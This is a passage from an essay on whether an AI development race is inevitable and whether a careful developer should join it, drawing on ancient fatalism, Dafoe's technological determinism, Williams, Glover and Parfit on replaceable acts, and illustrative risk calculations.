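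The same correction applies inside the laboratory. When the director says "we have to race", she might be speaking for her company, her country or the handful of laboratories at the frontier, and the best choice for one of these could be a poor one for another. A plan for all the frontier laboratories can still be useful to her, even though she runs only one, because she can propose it to the others. But Grace is probably too optimistic when she suggests that anyone who can talk can use somebody else's strategy. The director can predict and perhaps encourage a proposal from the Chinese government, but she can't make it herself, so her decision about the tests has to allow for the possibility that it never comes.

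## The argument that the race is inevitable

Some people would tell the director that the race is inevitable, so she is wasting her time asking whether anyone should take part in it. The conclusion of this inevitability argument is that there is no real alternative to racing, not that racing is a good idea. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), the blogger natezsharpe complains that some circles treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom, discussing when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether anyone can make it do what its makers intend, but not whether to build it.

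### Four things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls the race inevitable could be making any of four claims:

1. No one could prevent it.
2. It will happen whatever anyone does.
3. It will happen whatever I do.
4. It is very likely.

The strongest form of the claim that an AI race is inevitable is that it will happen whatever anyone does. If a large comet had been heading for Earth in 1200, nothing people did could have stopped it from hitting. An AI race can't be like that, because it consists of human acts, such as raising money, buying chips and releasing models before testing is finished. If everyone stopped doing these things, there would be no race. And if the claim were true, nobody would have a choice about racing, so arguments for racing would be as useless as arguments against it.

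The claim that no one could prevent the race is more plausible. If nobody knows a safe's combination, nobody is able to open it, even though the right sequence of turns would. Similarly, the race would end if every developer stopped, but perhaps no person, company or government has the means to make them stop. In that case, trying to abolish the race would be a waste of effort. The director would still have to decide whether to join it and which tests to run. She might also be able to slow it down, which could be worthwhile even if she couldn't prevent it.

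Almost everybody can truthfully say that the race will happen whatever they do. An engineer who resigns from a laboratory, for example, doesn't end it. The claim is much less obviously true for an American president, whose choice might greatly change the odds that China races. If the race will happen whatever I do, I can't count its existence among the harms of my joining it. But I might still make it faster or more reckless. (That someone else would take my place is a separate argument.) So the race's inevitability doesn't settle whether I should join, just as the fact that some people will drive drunk tonight whatever I do doesn't settle whether I should drive drunk.

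The claim that a race is very likely does even less to settle whether to race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the American and Chinese governments will seriously try to agree on restraint. She thinks they have a 50% chance of success if they try and none if they don't. She therefore gives restraint a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% and racing 95%. Her forecast of racing is so high mainly because she expects the governments not to try. If they did try, it would fall to 50%.

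A forecast that a race is 95% likely can't show that no one could prevent it, because the forecast already includes a guess about what governments will do. In conversation, it is easy to round 95% up to "it's going to happen", then say "it's going to happen whatever we do", and conclude that no one could prevent it. Each step sounds like a rephrasing, but "whatever we do" adds the claim that governments' conduct makes no difference.

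Grace suspects that people who worry about AI have a related habit of treating any force, however weak, as irresistible. If a delay can't last forever, they count it as no delay, and if a regulation won't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She admits this may be unfair.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew a version of this mistake as the idle argument, or the lazy argument. It was one of several arguments for fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines as the view that the future is inevitable and we are powerless to shape it. Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), which he wrote in 44 BC, presents it roughly like this:

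1. If fate has it that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has it that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has it one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Anyone who accepted this would never do anything, which is how the argument got its name. Cicero also points out that it doesn't need the word "fate". One can say instead that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover, and the rest of the argument stays the same. So not believing in fate isn't enough to answer it. "Either there will be an AI race or there won't, so there's no point in trying to stop it" has the same form.

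Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He held that fate settles some events only together with the acts that produce them, and called such events "confatal". Milo can't wrestle at the Olympic games without an opponent, so if he is fated to wrestle there, he is also fated to have an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover *because* he calls a doctor. It is true that if he is going to recover then he will recover, but we can't infer from this that he would have recovered without the doctor.

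Chrysippus contrasted these with simple events, which are fated on their own. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, finds this a poor example because the time of Socrates's death depends on what Socrates does. He notes that Cicero may have mixed up his examples. A better example would be that Socrates will die eventually.

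An AI race is a very clear case of a confatal event, one fated only together with the actions that bring it about, because the race consists of people's decisions. Even if the laws of physics fixed all those decisions long ago, it doesn't follow that the race would have happened without them.

Cicero reports that the philosopher Carneades disliked this reply and rejected fate altogether. Carneades argued that if prior causes determined everything, nothing would be in our power, but some things plainly are. O'Keefe warns that Carneades was a sceptic who often argued for positions he probably didn't hold. Answering the idle argument doesn't require settling the debate about free will. Chrysippus has an answer if fate exists, and if Carneades is right, the argument's premise that everything is fated is false.

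But Chrysippus's reply has a limit, as his own example of the wrestler shows. Milo can't wrestle without an opponent, but he doesn't need any particular one, because if one man stays at home the organisers will find another. So the reply refutes the claim that the race will happen whatever anyone does, but a single laboratory can still say that the race will happen with or without it.

The idle argument also counts against racing, because if the future is settled, then so is the winner of the race. Yet hardly anyone who uses the argument to dismiss restraint concludes that hurrying is pointless too. Nick Bostrom noticed a similar asymmetry in *Superintelligence* (2014). When a government proposes to cut funding for a risky field, researchers object that the cut is futile because somebody will develop the technology anyway, but they almost never make that objection to a proposed increase in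 their funding.

### The best case for inevitability

Someone who believes the race is inevitable can accept that it consists entirely of human choices and still argue that competition leaves nobody with the power to stop it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave perhaps the most careful account of how this could work in "On Technological Determinism" (2015).

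Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society as it does so. Many historians and sociologists use the term only as a criticism. They study in detail how particular people designed a bicycle or an aircraft, and they find choices and many dead ends. Dafoe accepts those findings but thinks other patterns appear over centuries and across whole civilisations. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he compares the determinist to someone who has noticed that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. In his analogy, scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss this person, who still needs to explain how the Moon raises the sea.

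Dafoe's mechanism is military and economic competition:

1. A new technology gives an advantage in war or trade to the groups that use it.
2. Any group is free to ignore it, and some do, but at least one group adopts it.
3. That group becomes richer or stronger and puts pressure on the others.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or lose resources to those who have it.
5. Leaders who see this coming adopt the technology before anybody forces them to.

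For the last step, Dafoe borrows an idea from the history of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes, and governments can likewise imagine losing a war without losing one, so competition can drive decisions even in a long peace. Dafoe answers the old saying that technology merely opens a door, without forcing us to do anything, by arguing that competition forces us through it.

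His main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. (Historians have questioned whether Japan ever gave up guns so completely.) Japan's way of life lasted for as long as stronger countries left it alone. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to come back with more ships. Japan went through fifteen years of upheaval and then modernised very quickly.

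One case can't establish a general law, but Milner and Solstad find a similar pressure in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because those leaders fear attack or coercion by countries that have it.

Dafoe also argues that persuading a few inventors to do something else would probably not have prevented modern AI. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with those ideas, so if one researcher had missed the breakthrough, another would probably have found it.

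### Where the mechanism stops working

Even if all of this is right, Dafoe's mechanism works only when competition is severe enough that those who hold back lose. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he adds that a claim about losing ground to an adversary still has great force in domestic politics.

Dafoe's evidence concerns long stretches of history. Japan, protected by the sea, held out against competition for about two centuries, and most people who want restraint in AI would be very happy with two decades. A theory that competition wins in the end is little help in judging whether the United States and China could wait until 2040.

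The technology also has to benefit whoever adopts it. Competition favours groups that use steamships because steamships do what their owners want. If superintelligence would escape its makers' control, adopting it first would be no advantage. But leaders act on the advantage they expect, so a government that overestimates its ability to control AI may well build superintelligence, wrongly expecting an advantage.

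Finally, the mechanism needs at least one group to adopt the technology when the others don't. If only a few groups can adopt it, and they can make a binding agreement not to, the mechanism never gets past the second step. Such an agreement is easier to imagine for AI systems that need enormous data centres than for an idea that a student can try at home, although cheaper computing would gradually weaken it. Dafoe doesn't treat the race as inevitable. In the same interview he describes global coordination as almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome, since a coordinated world could limit its use of AI to what was safe.

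Critics still worry that calling a future inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine alternatives. Dotson (2015) is one of several scholars who study how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable and how that belief affects politics. Dafoe replies to the critics that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will spend their effort on changes that the system fully counteracts. That is sensible advice about where to direct effort, but someone who believed the inevitability argument wouldn't make any.

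Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is even broader than Dafoe's theory. According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. On this view, if superintelligence is possible, somebody will build it eventually. But the conjecture doesn't specify whether that will happen in 2030 or 2300, or whether the builders will be racing. It is compatible with the slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. Even in that slowdown, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and the pace of change would feel faster than in any earlier period of history.

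Bostrom himself concluded that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He thinks the idea is important but hard to apply, because someone has to identify two workable paths and predict where each would lead. The market may also have produced the safer technology anyway. He suggests that without researchers motivated by safety, some of the techniques that make chatbots behave well might have arrived about two years later. A two-year delay matters little over a century, but it does matter if something dangerous would arrive during those two years.

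### What people won't do and what they can't do

The political philosopher David Estlund has argued for years that people confuse what others won't do with what they can't do, including in "Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy" (2011). One of his examples is dancing like a chicken in front of an audience. A professor almost certainly won't do this during a lecture, but he is able to. Estlund concludes that a moral standard isn't mistaken merely because people will never meet it. A man who dumps his rubbish by the road isn't excused by the fact that he'll do it again next week.

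Most of the evidence for an AI race is about what people are unwilling to do. A forecaster looks at what laboratories have done before and what they stand to gain. An executive who says "we can't slow down" usually means that her company would lose customers or investors if it did. The company could still slow down, though it may have a good reason not to.

The distinction is harder to apply to a group, because no director can make the whole industry stop the way a professor can start dancing by himself. Her rivals' unwillingness to stop limits her as much as an inability to stop would, unless something she does would change their minds.

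In "Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration" (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith argue that calling an outcome feasible makes sense only if we specify who would bring it about and in what circumstances. On their account, hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an option out, while soft constraints, such as economic, institutional and cultural ones, only make it less feasible. An option's feasibility depends on how likely the agent would be to succeed *if it tried*.

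This is a conditional forecast. In the example with the two governments, restraint had a 5% chance overall but a 50% chance if the governments tried, so by this measure it was fairly feasible but still very unlikely. Soft constraints can also change. A government that cannot check what happens in foreign data centres could pay for research into inspecting them, which would make an agreement more feasible in five years.

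However, someone with a phobia might easily pick up a spider if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. A president could be in a similar position if his party would remove him for opening negotiations. It is also unclear whether one awkward summit counts as trying or whether it takes years of serious diplomacy.

A more practical reply is that an option can be feasible and still be a bad basis for policy. Everyone could pay their taxes without any threat of punishment, but a treasury that relied on that would run out of money. Estlund agrees that institutions have to allow for how people will behave, but he denies that their behaviour sets the standard of what is right.

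Whether an unlikely success is worth attempting depends on how much would be lost if the attempt failed. Suppose an agreement on restraint would be worth 10 units more to the United States than racing, and an American attempt to get one has a 20% chance of success. If a failed diplomatic approach leaves the United States 0.5 units worse off, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 on average. Now suppose the United States instead stops its own development first, hoping that China will follow, and that this has the same 20% chance of success but loses 6 units if it fails. That attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 on average. The same pessimistic forecast can therefore be a good reason not to stop alone without being a reason not to propose a deal.

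### Have people ever held back from a valuable technology?

If competition made valuable technologies unstoppable, people would rarely slow one down. Grace lists about ten kinds of technology that she guesses have substantial economic value and that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and genetically modified food. Some of her examples are debatable. She says herself that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful, and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 has a more complicated history than a list can show.

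She starts with medicine. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban followed a trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was supposed to prevent. This is strong evidence that even an extremely valuable technology can be delayed for decades. But no country saw a rival's strep vaccine as a military threat, so the case is little evidence about competition between states.

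Genetic manipulation of humans is a better test, because a country that improved its citizens' abilities might gain on its rivals. Grace notes that countries barely pursue it, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. She thinks this happened without explicit coordination. That is not quite right, because a 1997 European convention prohibits heritable changes to the human genome in the countries that ratified it. But China and the United States did not ratify it, and they have been cautious too. The main difference from AI is speed, since edited children take twenty years to grow up and a country that holds back loses nothing for a long time. natezsharpe makes the same point about human cloning, and adds that moral revulsion made cloning easier to refuse.

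The third example is recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have combined from different organisms. In the 1970s the researchers themselves halted certain experiments, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed on safety guidelines. As with AI, a fairly small group of experts understood a powerful new technique and were unsure how dangerous it was. But they were mostly academics who depended on public grants, without investors waiting for a product. The research soon resumed, so Asilomar shows that scientists can pause to make rules, but not that they can give up a technology for good.

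Grace's most interesting evidence may be penicillin, a technology that nobody was trying to stop. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. That seems right, but the rest of the story supports Dafoe's argument, because mass production came during the Second World War, when governments wanted penicillin for their soldiers.

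Cases that involve military rivals are therefore more useful, and natezsharpe gives two. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1967 they agreed to keep them out of orbit. He acknowledges that these cases prove little. The tests moved underground and the arms race continued, while the ban on weapons in orbit was easy to verify. Restrictions on AGI would be much harder to verify, because the same chips and data can serve harmless or dangerous projects. The economic and military incentives to build AGI may also be far larger. He also notes that many of the successful agreements were made between 1963 and 1975, which may have been an unusually favourable period.

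He concludes that inevitability is "a choice, not a physical law". The cases support this by refuting the claim that people never hold back, but they don't show how often restraint succeeds, because he and Grace both collected successes and neither counted the failures. In 2025 he considered it infeasible and premature to stop all frontier development at once. He instead wants countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause, and developers to build systems that are autonomous, general or intelligent, perhaps two of these, but not all three. He admits that he leaves "as an exercise for the reader" how to keep enough actors from building the dangerous kind anyway, which believers in inevitability say nobody can do.

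*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) questions whether a pause would be hard to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run companies in the race, and all have said that AI poses a huge risk. Grace suggests that if they talked it over and decided they wanted a mutual pause, it would happen. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. China's leader would have to agree too, but Grace questions why that would be an obstacle. She asks whether nobody is able to reach him, or whether he wants to build AI however dangerous it is to his own country.

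The post is very short, and her questions have answers. A chief executive who stops work on the main product may soon lose the job, because boards and investors have a say. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Other companies could catch up during a pause, so they would have to join it. And a person can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still want to be the one who builds it, in which case an informal agreement wouldn't hold without inspections.

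These obstacles are real, but none of them is fixed. Governments can change competition law or grant an exemption from it, investors can change what they want, and engineers can work on inspections. Grace asks how likely a pause would be if these four men seriously tried to arrange one, and the fact that they were still competing when she wrote doesn't answer that.

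## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A laboratory can admit that a race consists of human choices and still say that its own choice changes nothing, because someone else would build the same system. The replacement argument is that one may or should build something because someone else otherwise would.

People use this forecast to support two conclusions. One is that building the system is excusable because it will exist anyway, so the developer adds no harm. The other is that building it is better than abstaining, because whoever would take the developer's place is less careful. Several AI companies have explained their own founding by some mixture of the two.

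The excuse that someone else will build it anyway assumes that a developer's entry into the race makes no difference. A developer who relies on it can't also claim that her laboratory makes AI safer. The excuse shows only that she may enter, because if entering does no harm, staying out does none either. Anyone who says that a careful developer *ought* to enter must rely on the claim about safety, which is harder to prove.

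### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the standard example for *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends that theory and Williams attacks it. George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies with an excuse for taking the job, that neither it nor the laboratory will go away if George refuses. He then adds a positive reason to take it, that the next candidate has no scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal.

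Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces overall. Williams thinks they would tell George to accept and would find the answer obvious, since his family gains and the research goes more slowly. He traces this to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that if only outcomes matter, I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do myself, even when another person's decision comes in between. If he refused, George would then be responsible for the extra research his replacement does.

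Williams objects that George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment of the kind people build their lives around, not a taste to be weighed against his other tastes. Utilitarianism requires George to set it aside because another chemist's ambitions have changed which choice has the best consequences. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense that it separates George from the convictions his actions come from. Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in this case.

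Williams allows that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his companion case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim will kill one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, but doesn't think this is obvious. He says that thinking about integrity doesn't solve such dilemmas by itself. He also doesn't rely on a general distinction between acting and failing to act, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases.

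He also says that if Jim refuses and the captain replies "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying, like most people who use that phrase. Likewise, if a careful AI developer stays out and a reckless one causes a disaster, the reckless one had alternatives too.

George is more like a reluctant engineer than the founder of an AI company. A founder who has always wanted to build AI doesn't betray her commitments by building it. If her life's work is making AI safe, she may even feel that staying out would betray it, so an appeal to integrity could support either choice. Williams also set aside the influence of George's decision on other people, because George isn't a public figure and the others had probably made up their minds. A famous researcher who starts a company can't assume that her decision won't influence others.

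### Whether a replaceable act does any harm

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover examines the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. He points out that every hired killer and torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody is always willing to take the job.

But Glover thinks that consequences decide what is right, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of course notes, summarises his position, an action that would genuinely make no difference isn't wrong. His answer is that most people who offer the excuse have overlooked some of the consequences. In the scientist's case he finds several:

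- The scientist could do something more useful instead. The other candidates may not care whether their work is useful, so they are less likely to do so.
- If he refuses on principle, weapons research loses a little of its standing among his colleagues. A candidate who merely fails to get the job has no such effect.
- He can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to deceive his employers for years, and may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

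Glover admits that these effects aren't always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no other prospects might still do best to accept.

AI developers more often make a small difference than none, and Glover uses a story about bandits to discuss small differences. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. They then have moral doubts, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his share of it, even if he spreads it across many people. The same applies to a laboratory that makes each of its rivals slightly hastier.

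Parfit makes a similar point about small chances in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If each of the many components in a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, engineers who ignored such chances would fairly soon face a catastrophe. Small chances also matter when the stakes are very high. With about eight billion people alive, a developer who raises the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point causes 800,000 deaths on average.

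It is harder to explain what is wrong with an act that makes no difference at all. Parfit imagines two men who shoot him at the same moment. His death is overdetermined, because either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway, but it's hard to believe that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's solution in 1984 was to look at what people do together. On this view, each gunman acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that kills someone, even if he makes no difference by himself.

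Parfit applied the same idea to a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims too slightly for anyone to notice, and together they cause severe pain. The principle he proposed for this case covers people who *believe* that enough of the others will act in the same way. So a developer can't escape the principle by forecasting that the others will go ahead, because her forecast is part of what makes her act wrong.

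Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. Your acts are part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what we should do. Each person may therefore act rightly, by doing the best he can, while the group acts wrongly. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, since people who can each do little alone can do much together. By this reasoning, a developer whose absence would change nothing doesn't act wrongly, even if the developers as a group do. But he also notes how hard it is to be sure that a real harm is overdetermined, and a gunman who thinks the other might miss has an ordinary reason not to shoot.

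Other philosophers explain the wrong by complicity, which means taking part in a wrong that others commit. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, whatever difference each of them made. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircrews took part that the absence of any one crew would not have saved the city. The book chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's 1984 view, and suggests that people's intentions separate wrong acts from permissible ones in these cases. If so, a founder who enters for the money and one who enters to make AI safer could differ morally even if they released identical systems. But anybody can claim good intentions. One could test the claim by asking the founder, before she starts, what evidence would make her leave.

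Glover distrusts refusals that are only about keeping one's own hands clean. He quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn's idea that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. He contrasts this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was to give a beggar an onion, so an angel holds out the onion to pull her to paradise. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it's her onion, and it breaks and she falls back in. The same criticism applies to a careful developer who stays out purely to avoid being involved, but only if her absence makes a disaster more likely. Other people would then bear the added risk for the sake of her clear conscience.

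### Replacement is a matter of degree

George's older friend knows that there is one job and that somebody else will take it. A new AI company doesn't fill a vacancy, so its entry usually increases the number of developers. If it stays out, some of its would-be staff and investors will go to other developers, but probably not all.

An engineer with a job offer from an existing laboratory is closer to George. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, starts with what he calls the Simple Analysis, which compares what a person would do in a job with what her replacement would do. He then points out that the replacement leaves another job open, which someone else fills, and so on. Suppose the engineer turns down the laboratory, which then hires a safety researcher from a university. Her refusal has taken someone away from safety research, unless the university also finds a replacement.

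The chain of replacements may also end at a job that nobody fills. If ten engineers refuse on principle and the laboratory finds only seven substitutes, it is three engineers short, an average of 0.3 per refusal. Refusing would then make a difference, though a smaller one than depriving the laboratory of a whole engineer.

The claim that someone else will build it also leaves open when and how carefully they will do so. A rival might finish two years later, with more testing or less. And the forecast may be wrong. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is that China won't slow down if the United States does.

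### Should a careful developer enter?

In an essay for *Time*, Grace lists factors that a simple picture of an arms race leaves out, including how much going slower improves safety, how much one developer's safety work protects everyone, how much the danger rises when others speed up, and how others respond. A founder could combine such factors in a rough calculation like the one below, where all the numbers are illustrative.

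Suppose she wants to minimise the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, and believes the following:

1. If she stays out, there is a 90% chance that others build advanced AI anyway. If they do, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%.
2. If she enters, somebody will certainly build it.
3. Her entry brings the date forward by one year. Each year of lost safety research adds 1 percentage point to the risk.
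4. Her caution, and the safety methods that rivals copy from her, take away 5 points.
5. Her rivals skip some tests to keep up with her, which adds 1 point.

If she stays out, the risk is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If she enters, it is 20 + 1 − 5 + 1 = 17%. Entry lowers the risk by only one point, partly because removing the 10% chance that nobody builds the system adds 0.1 × 20% = 2 points. Her entry helps only if its other effects lower the risk by more than those 2 points.

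The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were. In each cell, the risk if she enters comes first.

| What changes | Entry helps | Break-even | Entry harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that others build anyway | 100%: 17% against 20% | 85% | 70%: 17% against 14% |
| Years by which entry brings the date forward | 0: 16% against 18% | 2 | 4: 20% against 18% |
| Points of risk that her safety work removes | 8: 14% against 18% | 4 | 2: 20% against 18% |
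| Points of risk that hurried rivals add | 0: 16% against 18% | 2 | 4: 20% against 18% |

In the first row, the founder's entry lowers the risk by one point if the chance that others will build it anyway is 90%, but raises the risk by three points if that chance is 70%. She might well say "it's going to happen anyway" in either case, so a forecast that others will *probably* build is not enough to support the replacement argument.

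The one-point gain is also smaller than the likely error in any of the guesses behind it. The third row is the guess most open to bias, because she is judging her own carefulness and probably wants to start the company.

An advocate of competing could object that the calculation leaves out the main danger, that an authoritarian state wins. Aschenbrenner would certainly want to include it. Suppose that when others build, there is a further 10% chance that such a state comes to dominate the world, and that her entry halves this chance. The risk is now 0.9 × 30% = 27% if she stays out and 17% + 5% = 22% if she enters. Entry lowers the risk by five percentage points instead of one, and the chance that others build anyway has to exceed only about 73% for entry to lower the risk at all.

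The calculation also leaves out any loss from going without advanced AI. Prasad and Welch argue in *AI Race* that the United States has to compete, and one of their themes is exponential gaps in economic growth. If two equal economies grew at 10% and 2% a year, the first would be about four and a half times as large after twenty years. A country that waited for AI while its rival used it could fall behind like this without any catastrophe, and a founder who cared about that would have another reason to enter.

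These additions are fair and can reverse the result. But they are mostly reasons for a country to compete, and the founder is deciding whether to start one more company. If her closest competitors are also American, her entry may do little to keep China from winning, and Chinese developers can copy whatever she publishes or releases. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that going fast isn't clearly good "even selfishly" for the country or company that does it.

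### If every developer reasons this way

The founder treats the 90% as a fact about the world, but some of it may come from other founders using the same argument. According to the symmetry objection, if every developer builds because it expects the others to, each forecast comes true only because the other developers believe theirs.

Suppose that developers who want money or glory would build advanced AI with a probability of 60%, whatever careful people did. *Current Affairs*, a magazine of politics and culture, emphasises that whoever builds it first will make a vast fortune. The other 30 points come from careful founders who would prefer that nobody built it and who enter only because they expect others to. If all the careful founders stayed out, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.6 × 20% = 12%. Each founder is right that staying out *alone* is worse than entering, because the risk would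 be 18% instead of 17%, but they would all prefer 12%. Even if the remaining developers were more reckless and had a 25% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be only 15%.

Another problem with the positive case is that everyone who makes it believes she is the careful one. Grace's essay in *Time* compares AI developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway. Bob may be thinking the same about him. If the founder is no more careful than her rivals and has no safety methods they lack, her safety work doesn't lower the risk by the five points she claimed. The risk is then 22% if she enters and 18% if she stays out.

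Glover thinks it doesn't help to put the symmetry objection as the question "What if everyone did that?" He reports David Lyons's argument that we have to describe the act fully before we imagine everyone doing it. For the weapons scientist, the question becomes what would happen if everyone with his skills took such a job *whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*. The answer is the same as for the scientist alone. Glover points out that leaving other people's actual conduct out of the description can be disastrous. A state might disarm because it would be good if all states did, and be destroyed because none of the others had.

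The founder can therefore reply that she controls only one company and has to deal with the other developers as they are. If the rest are going to enter, she can choose between 17% and 18%, but not the 12%. The later Parfit would agree, since other people's acts are part of her circumstances. He would add that the careful founders, as a group, are acting wrongly.

This is a good reply, but she can use it only after finding out what the others would really do. Parfit describes two people who both want the best outcome and can't communicate. A credible joker has told each that the other will choose the worse option, so both choose it. Parfit blames the joker, not the moral theory the two were following. AI developers are better placed than this pair because, as Grace notes in *Time*, people can talk to each other, make commitments, check that others keep them, and lobby governments for rules.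 Until a founder has asked the other careful founders whether they would stay out if she did, she doesn't know that the 12% is unavailable.

Her entry also influences what others decide. Glover calls such an effect a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying lowers confidence and so puts off more buyers. When a founder known for her caution enters, other cautious people have more reason to think that advanced AI is coming regardless. She should count the extra entrants and hurry that her entry causes as reasons against it.

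A founder's reasoning may also spread. Glover considers the worry that if subtle arguments about consequences became popular, self-interested people would misuse them. He answers that a morality can consistently require its followers to keep some of their reasoning secret, as long as they rarely have to. A founder can hardly keep hers secret, because she has to explain to recruits and investors why she is building AI if she fears it, and less careful founders can then repeat the explanation.

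She could consistently enter and also support rules that would stop every developer, including herself. But Glover warned that if a weapons scientist campaigned against his own field, people unused to such subtle reasoning would think him a hypocrite, and his campaign would suffer. She could give people less reason to suspect her of hypocrisy by publicly promising to stop if her rivals did, and by letting them check that she had.

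## When a rival's expected racing makes racing the better choice

A founder can promise to stop if her rivals stop, but some rivals may keep going whatever she promises. If a developer or a government has good evidence that a rival will race, racing may be its best option. That depends on how likely the rival is to race and how good or bad each outcome would be, and a forecast of the rival's conduct covers only the likelihood.

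*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for choosing against an intelligent opponent. The person choosing needs a probability for each thing the opponent might do, a probability for each outcome given what both of them do, and a measure of how much she values each outcome. She then picks the option with the best average result. In one example, Daphne and Apollo bid for a rare book in a sealed-bid auction. Daphne can use her forecast of Apollo's bid to work out how likely a given bid is to win, but not what the book is worth to her. If it's worth $100 to her, she shouldn't bid $150, however sure she is that Apollo will bid $149.

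Grace makes the same point about AI with the Trojan horse. Several cities are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, trying to get one inside before their enemies do. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't make it wise to own a horse. Their hurry would be some evidence of treasure if they had looked inside, but not if each is hurrying because the others are. Grace wants people to distinguish what AI developers are doing from what is in their interest.

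### Grace's three games

Grace compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build something that costs 1 unit. In the *arms race*, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In the *suicide race*, both players lose their 10 units if anybody builds. In the *safety-or-suicide race*, if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. The table shows the average gain or loss for one player, calculated from her rules.

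| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
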